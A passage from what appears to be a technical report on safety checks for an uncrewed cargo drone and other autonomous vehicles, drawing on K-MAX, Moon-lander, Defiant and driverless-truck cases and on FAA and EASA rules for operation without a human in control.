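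In the final demonstration, a Marine with no experience of the system received a tablet and 15 minutes of training. The Office of Naval Research's *Special Delivery* (2017) reports that the Marine ordered supplies, then added a no-fly zone at the last moment, and the helicopter chose a different landing site by itself. Harper's *Autonomous Helicopters Seen as Wave of the Future* describes one flight in which the helicopter travelled about two miles (3 km), landed between buildings, waited while Marines unloaded it, then flew back.

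A photograph in *Marine Corps Shows Off Drone Helicopter for Cargo Ops* (2017) shows a backup pilot in the cockpit. The landings were therefore checked by a person who could see the ground and act without link delay, a check the cargo drone lacks. The Office of Naval Research's announcement does not give the number of landings or how often the pilot had to step in. The trials are good evidence that software can find a landing site and revise its choice, but little evidence of how often it picks a bad one. Navy SBIR, a page from the Navy's small-business research programme, reports that the system also worked under operational conditions in a Marine exercise in May 2018.

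In October 2022, the manufacturer Sikorsky and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew a Black Hawk helicopter in Arizona with nobody on board. On one flight it carried medical supplies for 83 miles (134 km). On another, an operator on the ground told it to release a slung load and land nearby. In October 2025, Sikorsky presented a Black Hawk with cargo doors in place of the cockpit, which it planned to fly in 2026. That design has no room for a backup pilot, so a second system or a person on the ground has to check every landing.

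### Four Moon landers that misjudged the ground

A lander that has identified a good landing spot must still measure its distance from the ground. Between 2023 and 2025, four commercial landers carrying customers' cargo crashed or tipped over on the Moon after problems with that measurement.

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lander in April 2023. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. Its sensor correctly measured the increase in height, but the reading was much larger than the software's predicted value, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and stopped using its data. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s and estimated its height as zero while it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

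The company's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the designers had added this filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor, according to SpaceNews. The filter could not recover from a mistake, because once the software stopped using the sensor, it could no longer correct its estimate, and the correct readings continued to look wrong.

ispace had also moved the landing site from a flat plain to the Atlas crater after completing the design, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*. The company concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain on the new approach.

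The cargo drone faces a smaller version of the same problem on every trip. When it crosses from 20 m trees into the clearing, the height its laser measures suddenly increases by 20 m. If the software rejected the new reading, it could register a landing while the drone was still 20 m up, and cut the motors as Amazon's MK30s did. The designer should let the software accept an unexpected height once several readings in a row, or a second sensor such as a radar, confirm it, and the drone should hover until then.

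Odysseus, built by the American company Intuitive Machines, reached the Moon in February 2024 with a laser rangefinder that couldn't fire. The laser had a safety switch because it could injure people's eyes, and nobody had disabled the switch before launch. SpaceQ's *Simple error could have resulted in Intuitive Machines mission failure* reports that controllers discovered this by chance in lunar orbit, when they tried to use the laser for another purpose. Otherwise, they would have learned of it five minutes before touchdown, according to InnovationMap's *Houston, we have a problem*.

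SpaceNews reports that engineers took about an hour and a half to adapt the lander to a NASA laser it carried as an experiment. The lander still came down too fast and tipped over, according to the American Institute of Physics. Days later, the company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, said the lander hadn't been able to use the laser's readings because the engineers had missed a setting that marked the data as valid. It had landed using only cameras and motion sensors. Early reports had credited the laser with saving the landing.

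People found the first mistake and improvised well, but people had also made both mistakes. They would probably have caught the first before launch by firing the laser at a target, with suitable eye protection, and tracing the reading to the navigation software. The drone's staff can run an equivalent test in a minute by lifting the drone to a known height and checking the height shown in the software.

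Intuitive Machines' second lander, Athena, tipped over near the Moon's south pole in March 2025. Interference distorted its laser altimeter's readings and low sunlight made the ground hard to interpret, according to *The reason became known, why the private lunar rover Athena flipped over*. The company also said the craters looked different from those in its orbital images.

Three months later, ispace lost its second lander, Resilience. ispace (2025) traced the crash to a fault in the laser rangefinder. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #228*, the rangefinder gave correct readings only from about 1 km above the surface. The company had switched rangefinders because the supplier had discontinued the previous model. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the lander was falling at 42 m/s when contact ended 193 m above the ground. At that speed,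 it was less than five seconds from impact.

When ispace made its announcement, it had narrowed the fault to four possible factors but hadn't identified the exact one, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). ispace said that its software changes after the first crash had worked. The first lander was lost because it ignored a good sensor, and the second because it depended on a bad one. Making the filter stricter or looser wouldn't have prevented both losses, but adding a second height sensor of a different design might have.

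Automatic landing on the Moon can work. Four days before Athena tipped over, Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright after its software had twice steered it away from hazards.

### The K-MAX and the people beneath it

Lockheed Martin (2014), which supplied the uncrewed K-MAX jointly with the helicopter maker Kaman, says the aircraft carried more than 4.5 million pounds (about 2,000 tonnes) of cargo in nearly three years. During the first deployment, from December 2011 to May 2012, two helicopters flew 485 missions in 525 hours, according to NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*.

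The K-MAX helicopters needed a fairly large team. The journalist Axe, in *Robotic Resupply*, estimated its size from a photograph of around a dozen contractors and fewer than ten Marines. If the photograph shows the whole team, each helicopter needed about ten people. The K-MAX kept aircrews and truck drivers away from enemy fire, but it didn't save much labour.

At first, a pilot had to shut down the helicopter at the base so that others could refuel it and attach the next load, which took 20 minutes. This fell to 6 or 7 minutes when the Marines received permission to attach cargo while it hovered. They saved time by giving up the safety of a shutdown, and people now worked under an uncrewed helicopter in flight. With a crewed helicopter, the ground team could look to the pilots and crew chiefs for guidance. Tourtelot (2012), in *Marines get ‘hot hook-up,’ pioneer new technique*, reports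 that a remote operator and a spotter replaced them.

Unloading was also dangerous because the K-MAX's tilted rotors sweep within a few feet of the ground. Lamberth (2012) writes in *3D MAW (FWD) explores the use of unmanned helicopters* that the Marines introduced a procedure to protect people nearby. NAVAIR lists the lack of a remote shutdown switch among the deployment's problems. If someone had walked towards the blades, the operator could have moved the helicopter but not stopped its rotors.

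On 5 June 2013, a K-MAX helicopter crashed as it approached an outpost with 2,000 pounds (900 kg) of food hanging underneath. The team expected a headwind of 15 mph (24 km/h), but the helicopter met a tailwind, and the load began to swing. The remote pilots tried to turn the helicopter into the wind, but the swinging grew until the aircraft came down on the landing zone (Lamoth, 2014, *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing*). Nobody was hurt.

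Investigators found that the crash was preventable and that the pilots had intervened too slowly. They also found that people near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the pilots that the helicopter was out of control. UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, which carries the longer version of Lamoth's article, says the report also blamed "insufficient programming", which left the helicopter unable to recover by itself.

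The programming was more to blame than the pilots. A load on a 15 m line completes a swing about once every 8 seconds. A correction that arrives 4 seconds late, or half a swing, pushes the load the wrong way and makes the swing bigger. A remote pilot who has to notice the swing, decide and send a command can easily be that late. A sensor on the hook and a simple on-board monitor could have abandoned the approach much earlier. The Marine Corps said it had responded with new tactics, techniques and procedures, a kind of remedy that its own department ranks last.

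StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2013) reports more than 1,300 missions before the crash, which gives a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of roughly one in 270 missions. That risk was acceptable to the Marines because the alternative was a truck convoy on mined roads. The cargo drone's recipients face no such dangerous alternative, and their landings must go wrong no more than once in 50,000 attempts.

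### Lowering the cargo on a line

The drone can hover over the clearing and lower the load on a tether instead of landing. Wing's drones do this from about 7 m, while Zipline's newer ones stay about 100 m up and lower a container that steers itself with small fans. This keeps the rotors away from the recipients and makes soft or sloping ground much less of a problem.

A hook that opens when the weight comes off can release the load without any software. It would also open if the load came to rest on a branch, so the drone should keep the hook locked until the length of line it has let out matches its height above the ground. If somebody pulls on the line after the load has touched down, the winch should release the line.

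Lowering cargo on a line from a hovering drone also has dangers. A drone that fails 20 m up reaches the ground in two seconds, so the recipients have to stay back until it has left. The load can swing, as it did under the K-MAX. Hovering also uses energy that the drone needs for the flight home, and the drone can't rest on the ground while it waits for the supervisor. For untrained recipients and a light load, a line still seems better than landing, because it keeps the blades out of reach even when someone ignores instructions.

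### Setting off without an inspection

If the drone does land, no one qualified will be there to inspect it before it takes off again. Before the rotors start, it can check its battery, temperatures and tilt, and send the supervisor pictures of its legs and propellers. After the supervisor approves the restart, the drone can run each motor slowly and measure the vibration, which often reveals a chipped blade.

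The drone can then rise to just under 1 m and hover for a few seconds. The thrust should match its empty weight of 20 kg. If it needs enough thrust to lift 25 kg, the cargo is still attached, and if the thrust rises but the drone doesn't, a strap has probably caught on something. In either case, it can land again. None of these tests reliably detects a hairline crack, so the designer should make the legs and propeller mounts strong enough to survive a harder landing than the software permits.

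### Verdicts for loading, landing and departure

The table assumes that the drone lands at the clearing.

| Step | Verdict | What provides the check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the load | Human check | Staff weigh the drone at each leg, pull on the straps and inspect them | A strap that wears through in flight |
| 3. Take off from the base | Unchecked | Nothing, since the pad is empty and staff inspected the drone beforehand | A broken drone |
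| 8. Choose a landing spot | Human check | The software proposes a spot, and the supervisor sees the picture and the measured slope | Soft ground; thin wires |
| 9. Descend and touch down | Redundant check | A separate laser monitor, a second height sensor and 10.5 m of clear space | A hidden ditch; someone who runs in faster than 3 m/s |
| 10. Stop the rotors | Redundant check | Laser height and a leg switch must agree | Rotors that keep turning on the ground |
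| 11. Release the cargo | Redundant check | The latch has no power until the legs carry weight and the rotors have stopped | The wrong person takes the load |
| 12. Restart the rotors | Human check | The supervisor sees all round the drone and approves | Someone who steps in after the approval |
| 13. Lift off from the clearing | Redundant check | A separate monitor compares thrust with empty weight during a low hover | A hairline crack |
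| 14. Land at the base | Unchecked | Nothing, since the pad is empty | A broken drone |

Step 12 needs an addition because a supervisor's approval can be out of date within seconds. A child moving at 3 m/s can cross the 10.5 m around the drone in less than four seconds, and the link delay may take up two of those. The drone should therefore sound a warning before the supervisor looks, and it should be able to use its own cameras to cancel the restart until the blades begin to move.

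## What the vehicle does when a link or a system fails

After a failure, a vehicle can continue, return, wait, stop or deliberately end its journey. The safest choice depends on what still works and what is nearby.

EASA distinguishes abnormal situations from emergencies. In an abnormal situation, normal procedures no longer work but nobody is in immediate danger, so a contingency procedure returns the drone to normal flight or lands it safely. In an emergency, the crew has lost control, and emergency procedures are meant to regain it or limit the harm until the flight ends.

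### The same stop in different places

A truck that stops on a private oilfield road delays the trucks behind it, but on a mountain pass the same stop can cause a fatal crash. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs about 110 m to stop if its driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If a bend hides the truck until the car is 60 m away, the car hits it. A truck that can still move should therefore drive slowly to a straight stretch before it stops. At 2 m/s, it covers 100 m in less than a minute.

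A ship that loses power in mid-ocean can often wait for days. A ship drifting at 1 m/s towards a coast 20 km away runs aground in less than six hours, and its anchor helps only if the water is shallow enough. Fallback arrangements are central to a ship's approval under the IMO's MASS Code, according to Kasimatis's article for the ship classification society DNV, *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. An arrangement that is safe in mid-ocean may be unsafe near land, so the ship needs a different one for each part of its voyage.

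The cargo drone has only minutes of reserve power. If its battery lasts 150 minutes when cruising and the round trip takes 120, it has 30 minutes of cruising in reserve. Hovering takes more power than flying on wings, and if it takes three times as much, the reserve lasts 10 minutes.

### The cargo drone's decision table

Losing the link over the forest doesn't immediately endanger anyone, because the drone checks its route, traffic and energy on board. The link may also return within seconds. The drone can therefore continue for two minutes, or 2.4 km, before it turns back. It shouldn't continue for much longer, because without the link no supervisor can approve a landing spot or warn it about hazards such as a rescue helicopter. Each extra kilometre outbound adds two kilometres of unsupervised flight.

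If the link drops during the descent while the drone is above about 3 m, the drone should climb away and take the cargo home, because once it lands it can't restart its rotors without approval. Below that height, it should finish landing, because climbing is more dangerous.

Without satellite positioning, the drone can follow its route only as long as terrain matching keeps its position error small. In the earlier example, the edge of the route was 200 m from the middle and the drone needed about 100 m to react and turn, which leaves 100 m for position error. If the error grows by 1% of the distance flown, it reaches 100 m after 10 km without a match, or about eight minutes. With a 5 m/s wind towards the edge, the drone can fly only about 6 km without a match.

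Staff can prepare for this by choosing reserve landing sites, such as gravel banks, from recent images. Seven evenly spaced sites would be 9 km apart, so the drone would always be within 4.5 km of a site, the base or the clearing. The terrain-matching software can also use gravel banks as landmarks.

Four kinds of failure make six possible pairs, which the drone also needs rules for:

| Failure | What the drone does | Who decides |
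|---|---|---|
| Link lost en route | Continues for two minutes, then flies home | Drone, unchecked |
| Satellite positioning lost | Flies home by terrain matching, or lands at a reserve site if it finds no match | Drone decides to return; staff choose the sites beforehand |
| Low battery | Flies home if it can, otherwise to the nearest site it can reach | Drone, checked by the separate energy monitor; staff choose the sites beforehand |
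| Landing spot blocked | Proposes another spot, hovers for up to five minutes, then flies home | Supervisor approves the spot; drone decides to return, unchecked |
| Link and satellite positioning | Turns back at once, using terrain matching | Drone decides to return; staff choose the reserve sites beforehand |
| Link and battery | Flies home if it can, otherwise lands without approval | Staff set the order of preference beforehand |
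| Link and landing spot | Flies home at once | Drone, unchecked |
| Satellite positioning and battery | Flies to the nearest site it can recognise | Staff choose the sites beforehand |
| Satellite positioning and landing spot | Flies home at once, to save energy for a less direct route | Drone, unchecked |
| Battery and landing spot | Lands elsewhere in or near the clearing | Supervisor, from areas that staff choose beforehand |

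The decision to fly home needs no human or redundant check if the drone has enough energy, because a mistaken return only means a missed delivery and the on-board checks still run during the flight. People have to decide in advance where the drone may land away from the base, and they have to set the base, not the last take-off point, as the place it returns to.

Two sensible rules can conflict when a drone loses its link and its battery is low. Suppose a battery fault 50 km out leaves enough energy for 36 km. The drone can't get home, but it can reach a clearing 22 km ahead, although nobody can approve the landing without the link. If no reserve site is within reach, it can come straight down into the forest.

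With the earlier figures, landing at the clearing is safer than a steep descent. A steep descent covers about 10 m², so over land with 5 people per square kilometre it kills someone about once in 20,000 descents. At the clearing, the landing program errs once in 500 attempts, the monitor stops 99 of every 100 errors, and a bad landing hits 0.1 people on average, which gives one death in 500,000 landings.

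This result depends on how reliably the monitor stops bad landings and how many people are in the forest. At 5 people per square kilometre, the clearing is safer if the monitor stops more than 75% of bad landings. At 0.5 people per square kilometre, the monitor has to stop more than 97.5%. The drone cannot measure the population density or its monitor's success rate during the flight, so staff should do this calculation before departure.

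### Keeping a failed drone out of neighbouring areas

SORA calls this containment. The drone may fly only inside an operational volume, which is its planned route plus a margin for contingency procedures. A ground risk buffer surrounds the volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down there. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and a drone reaches it only if every procedure has failed.

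The adjacent area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at its maximum speed, but at least 5 km and at most 35 km. At 30 m/s, that is 5.4 km. For a drone up to 3 m in size at SAIL II, with no credit for people being indoors, the average population density there sets the containment level:

| People per km² in the adjacent area | Level | What the design must achieve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
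| Under 500 | Low | No probable single failure takes the drone out of its volume | Designer's declaration, design review and a test of how the flight ends |
| Under 5,000 | Medium | As for low, and no single failure takes it beyond the buffer | Tests, analysis or valid simulation |
| Under 50,000 | High | As for medium, but even unlikely single failures must not take it out of its volume | As for medium, and EASA verifies the design |
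| More | None | The operation falls outside this category | |

A gathering of 40,000 people within 1 km also raises the required containment level to high. More reliable operations need less containment, and at SAIL IV the low level is enough for densities up to 50,000 people per square kilometre.

At every level, a person or a system must begin ending the flight as soon as the drone leaves its volume. From the medium level upwards, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer. EASA's examples of how to ensure this are an independent flight termination system, an independent second control system that ends the flight in a controlled way, and a tether. The independent flight termination system is therefore not strictly required.

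The cargo drone probably needs only low containment, which the operator can meet by having the supervisor press a button. That procedure fails when the link does, so the operator should add an on-board termination system that works without the link, even though SORA doesn't require one.

Designers can choose a numerical target instead of the single-failure rule. For low and medium containment, the target is that the drone leaves its volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3,000 hours without the drone leaving its volume, ten times the test hours for SAIL II. Few designers have a reason to measure the rate, because EASA accepts a simple written explanation with diagrams as evidence for the single-failure rule for low containment.

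Averaging population density over the whole adjacent area can obscure the higher density around a town. For example, if a straight 72 km route has a town of 60,000 people within 5.4 km of the base, the adjacent area covers about 870 km², so the town adds only 69 people per square kilometre to the average. Within 5.4 km of the base, the density is about 650 people per square kilometre, which would call for medium containment. EASA uses the average because it assumes that a runaway drone's direction and flight time are random. Even under that assumption, some starting points are more dangerous than others, so an operator should calculate the density separately for the stretch near the town.

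The buffer also has to match how the drone comes down. A buffer as wide as the drone's maximum height suits a machine that falls steeply. A winged drone that loses power at 100 m and glides 10 m for every metre it drops can travel 1 km. If a parachute lowers a drone from the same height at 5 m/s, a 10 m/s wind can carry it 200 m. EASA allows authorities to require a glide calculation and expects operators who use parachutes to consider the wind.

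### Defiant, a ship that nobody can repair at sea

The cargo drone returns to staff after two hours, but DARPA's crewless ship Defiant is meant to spend months at sea, so worn parts must be dealt with before it returns to base for inspection.

Defiant is 180 feet (55 m) long, and its designers made no provision for people on board. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of the ship's trials, reports that leaving out passageways let the designers make the hull only as wide as its largest piece of equipment. The simple hull should also allow repairs at yards that normally service yachts and tugs. But no technician can live on board to fix faults during the voyage. DARPA's programme manager, Greg Avicola, calls reliability without people the "new hardest problem".

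Spare capacity can replace some maintenance. Suppose a ship needs two working generators and each has a 20% chance of failing during the voyage:

| Generators on board | Chance that at least two still work |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 97% |

These figures assume that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop all four. Spare generators also help only if the ship can isolate a broken one without assistance. In November 2026, the company Arc announced a power system for Defiant that monitors itself and resolves faults without people, according to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026). The system also allows high-voltage equipment to start remotely, a task that once required a technician.

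An engineer at Serco, the builder, said in Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* that the design target was 90% reliability over a year at sea. If failures occur at a constant rate, that target allows an average of one mission-ending failure in about 83,000 hours. By the rule of three, one ship would have to sail for 28 years without such a failure to show that the design meets the target.

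The published trials are much shorter. DARPA had planned a demonstration of several months starting in spring 2025, but Defiant did not leave for the open ocean until September. It covered more than 1,100 nautical miles (2,000 km) in five days and reached California. There it received water through a refuelling hose with nobody on board, though people handled the equipment on the other vessel. It then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles, and engineers spent the winter making it more reliable. In March 2026, the ship was undergoing final acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery software.

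DARPA had posted no results from a voyage of several months by November 2026. Even if nothing failed in the first five days, that would rule out only failure rates above one every 40 hours. A smaller crewless boat, the T38 Devil Ray, ran longer, going 192 hours without an escort and returning by itself, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026).

Defiant's stated time at sea is now up to 90 days in MarineLink but still up to a year in DARPA's log. The 90 days may be the length of a planned mission rather than a lower target. Either way, the evidence from Defiant so far is stronger for crossing open water without a crew than for going months without repairs.

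### Warning others after a stop

US truck drivers who stop on a highway must set out warning triangles within ten minutes, one about 10 feet (3 m) from the truck and the others about 100 feet (30 m) behind and ahead. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. The developers Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but the US truck-safety regulator, FMCSA (2024), refused. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the agency found the request included too few monitoring controls.

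Aurora sued, then dropped the case when it received a temporary waiver. The first waiver ran for three months from 10 October 2025, according to FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025). In that time, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles (800,000 km) and used the lights for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026).

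On 7 October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles. Other operators of driverless trucks can join the exemption. The beacons must come on within five minutes, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on. Operators must report within five days any crash that happens while the beacons are required (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons*, 2026). The beacons also need a redundant power supply (Infobae, *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los*, 2026).

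The waiver period is weak evidence of safety. FMCSA confirmed that no truck had crashed with its lights on, but ten hours without a crash rule out only a rate above about one crash every three hours. The studies FMCSA reviewed are more useful. Infobae reports that other drivers braked or changed lanes farther from the truck when they saw the lights than when they saw triangles.

A drivers' association, OOIDA, objected that the lights might fail, that the truck might be lying on its side, and that lights on the cab don't work near a bend. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, and that it had no data suggesting the lights fail more often. This answers the first two objections better than the last. Near a bend, drivers have to place a triangle up to 500 feet (150 m) back, where approaching traffic can see it, but the bend hides lights on the cab along with the truck. With only those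 lights as a warning, the car on the mountain pass would have just 60 m to stop. Driverless trucks should therefore avoid stopping near bends whenever they can still move.

The exemption may not end the dispute. A van driver has challenged the earlier waivers in court. On 5 October the court refused to suspend them, and he asked it that same day to reconsider.

### Finding the vehicle and its cargo

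If the cargo drone comes down halfway along its route after navigating without satellites, its last reported position could be wrong by 360 m. The recovery crew would have to search about 0.4 km² of forest. One person who can see 10 m to each side would need about ten hours to cover it, walking about 20 km at 2 km/h. A small radio beacon with its own battery would save most of that time.

The crew must also be able to make the drone safe. After an emergency landing, the software should lock the motors until someone removes a physical key or plug, so that a returning link can't restart them. The cargo may still be useful or dangerous. If a medicine box stays cold for 12 hours and the crew needs nine hours just to walk there, the operator should send a replacement without waiting for the search. A label on the box should say what is inside and whether it is safe to touch, because someone who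 finds it may not have phone coverage to call and ask.

### Testing failures that rarely happen

If the link and battery fail together once in 10,000 missions, an operator has only a 7% chance of seeing it happen in 750 missions. Engineers therefore use fault injection, deliberately causing faults by disconnecting a sensor, delaying its data or freezing its last reading. A frozen reading is often harder to detect than a missing one, because a satellite receiver that keeps reporting the same plausible position still appears to work.

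Simulation makes it practical to test many combinations of failures and mission phases. Testing each of the ten failures in the decision table in five phases gives 50 cases. Sixty successful runs of each case would show, with 95% confidence, that the drone responds correctly at least 95% of the time. That takes 3,000 simulated flights, which a computer can run without endangering anyone.

Engineers can then fly the safer cases over empty ground and compare the results with the simulation. At the medium containment level, EASA accepts simulation of the procedures that end a flight only if the applicant proves that the simulation is valid for that purpose. If the designer's assumptions about wind or battery wear are wrong, a simulation that uses them can repeat the same error in all 3,000 runs.

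Tests that deliberately cut the link should include partial failures as well as switching off the transmitter. If pictures still reach the base but commands no longer reach the drone, the supervisor may believe the link works. The drone should therefore judge the link by the messages it receives. Another useful test restores the link for one second in every 90. If each restoration resets the two-minute timer, the drone never turns back. Engineers can fix this by having the drone count the total time without a link over the last ten minutes.

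Testing flight termination in the air can destroy the drone. Engineers can instead test the motor cut-off on the ground, then drop a cheap airframe of the same shape and weight to measure how far it travels. They should also cut the link in some tests without warning the base staff. The drone can land at the base without a check only if the pad is empty, so the staff have to clear it even when nobody can tell them when the drone will arrive.

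## What regulators and standards accept without a human in control

An operator who has found a suitable check for every step of the cargo drone's flight still needs permission to fly it. This section compares the rules for aircraft, ships, road vehicles and work machines on four points: whether a step may run while nobody can intervene, who is responsible if it goes wrong, what evidence the authority wants, and whether the rule assumes infrastructure that a remote place lacks.

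These rules cover a vehicle, a type of software or a whole operation. Few mention individual steps, so the operator has to work out how the rules apply to steps such as choosing a landing spot or restarting the rotors.

### The proposed American drone rule

American operators who fly drones beyond the pilot's sight have mostly relied on individual permissions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108. By law, it must issue the final version within 16 months, by 7 December 2026. On 3 December, AVweb (2026) reported that the final rule was still due and that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July.

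The final text may not differ much from the proposal. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told a drone industry event that the public version "is very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026). But the FAA had reopened part of the proposal for comment in January, so the most disputed provisions could still change.

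The proposal replaces the pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role requires a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which reports that industry groups say this effectively rules out manual control. A coordinator might tell the cargo drone to hold or return, but could not steer it with a joystick.

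This division of work is sensible for a remote clearing because, over a slow link, a person can still reject a landing spot but can't steady a drone in a gust. The K-MAX pilots who tried to correct a swinging load from a distance reacted too late.

Manual control makes more sense for an operator who flies simple jobs nearby. A proposal published in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 and add a category for low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot flies by hand or along a simple programmed route. The delivery company DroneUp goes further and opposes removing the remote pilot from Part 108 at all. It argues that the title "flight coordinator" is ambiguous and lacks the training standards of established aviation jobs. The missing training standards matter more than the ambiguous title, because a coordinator who rarely intervenes needs practice more than a licence to fly by hand.

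Part 108 would allow a drone to fly on after losing its link, but only as a contingency. Operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have a procedure for losing it. The cargo drone's operator therefore could not plan to fly the second half of the route without a link, even if the software can handle it. The drone would need a satellite or relay link that normally works the whole way. The FAA would decide case by case on proposals to fly several drones at once.

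The proposal would also require flights to start from pre-designated locations with controlled access, and operators to identify their landing and loading areas. The base easily meets the access requirement, but the clearing probably doesn't, because the drone takes off again from there and nobody stops people from walking in. Lowering the cargo on a line could avoid this problem, since the drone would then take off only from the base.

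Drones would also depend on automated data service providers to help keep them apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. An operator could be its own provider. Either way, a drone that loses its link also loses any traffic warnings sent over it, so it needs its own means of avoiding other aircraft. VAI's *Part 108*, from a helicopter industry association, calls for the FAA to audit these providers.

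The FAA would require less evidence before approval than it does for crewed aircraft. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry-agreed standards instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate, even for some drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg). Low-risk operators would need a permit. Operators with larger fleets or heavier or faster drones would need an operating certificate and a safety management system.

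Reporting would make up for some of this. Operators would have to give the FAA each drone's total flight hours and its losses of control and communication. The FAA could then calculate an upper bound on each model's failure rate.

### Which aircraft has to give way

The proposed Part 108 would also change which aircraft has the right of way. Drones would have to yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B Out, a radio that many of them carry. According to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would keep their right of way only when flying to or from an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or over densely populated areas. Over the forest, a light aircraft without a transmitter would have to give way to the cargo drone.

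A pilot who is required to give way to a drone would often see it too late to do so. A drone 3 m across looks as wide from 545 m as a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan does from 2 km. If the pilot first notices the drone at 545 m and the two are closing at 70 m/s, they will collide in about 8 seconds. FAA guidance for pilots puts the time needed to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away at 12.5 seconds. A rule that gives the drone priority therefore helps to decide who was at fault but does little to prevent the collision.

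More than half of the comments in the first round were about right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). The FAA then asked for more information about portable devices that would make crewed aircraft electronically visible without an installed transmitter. AVweb also reports that the GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, later identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance.

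Pilots' associations fear that the proposal increases the risk to crewed aircraft, according to FLYING journalist Daleo. VAI wants crewed aircraft always to have priority and drones always to carry technology that can detect them. DroneUp also opposes giving drones priority over unequipped aircraft, but would require every crewed aircraft to carry an electronic device. That would benefit DroneUp, because a radio receiver is lighter and cheaper than radar, but it would also benefit everyone else.

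### What EASA covers, and what it has only begun to explore

European drone law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. It excludes such flights from the lowest-risk category, but an authority can approve them after a risk assessment such as SORA. EASA's guidance does not count a flight phase as autonomous merely because the link has failed or an emergency procedure has begun. The cargo drone's flight home after a lost link is therefore not an autonomous operation, even though it matches Level 3B on EASA's scale for AI. If the operator knows that hills will block the link in one valley on every trip, it is much harder to argue that losing the link there is a failure.

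EASA is writing its rules for AI separately. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists a person or works with one. A system may learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, but it may not learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

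The proposal also excludes systems that keep learning in service. In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the training magazine Halldale that models must learn offline and that organisations may update them only through a controlled, documented process. A drone that adjusted its landing software after landing in each clearing would gradually invalidate its earlier test results.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet answered them and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. So the first proposal neither approves nor forbids a learned program that lands a drone with nobody able to intervene, and an authority has to judge such a program individually.

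The June 2026 edition of EASA's *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 03, covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge and logic. EASA took comments until 12 August. The paper is an early guide to future rules and is not binding.

Besides delegated oversight by an independent system, mefby describes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's article on human oversight, but that article requires oversight by "natural persons", and an independent system such as a laser monitor is not a natural person. EASA has some freedom because lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account in aviation rules, but the requirements do not apply directly. Still, a regulator's guidance alone can't settle whether a machine can satisfy a requirement for human oversight.

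Under the "net safety benefit" described in the same blog post, a developer whose AI system makes an operation demonstrably safer could earn a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That would be a real change, because certification has usually counted the harm from failures without crediting the accidents a system prevents. For the cargo drone, the reduction might help a program that avoids other aircraft, but it may be unavailable for the drone's most dangerous steps, which could kill someone.

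In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals for Levels 2 and 3A before 2035. These dates fit airliners better than drones, because the FAA has already allowed one person to supervise 16 of Wing's drones, and EASA's own example of Level 3A is a drone fleet.

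### The unfinished standard for machine learning

Developers also need an agreed method of showing that a learned program is good enough. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on one since 2019. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

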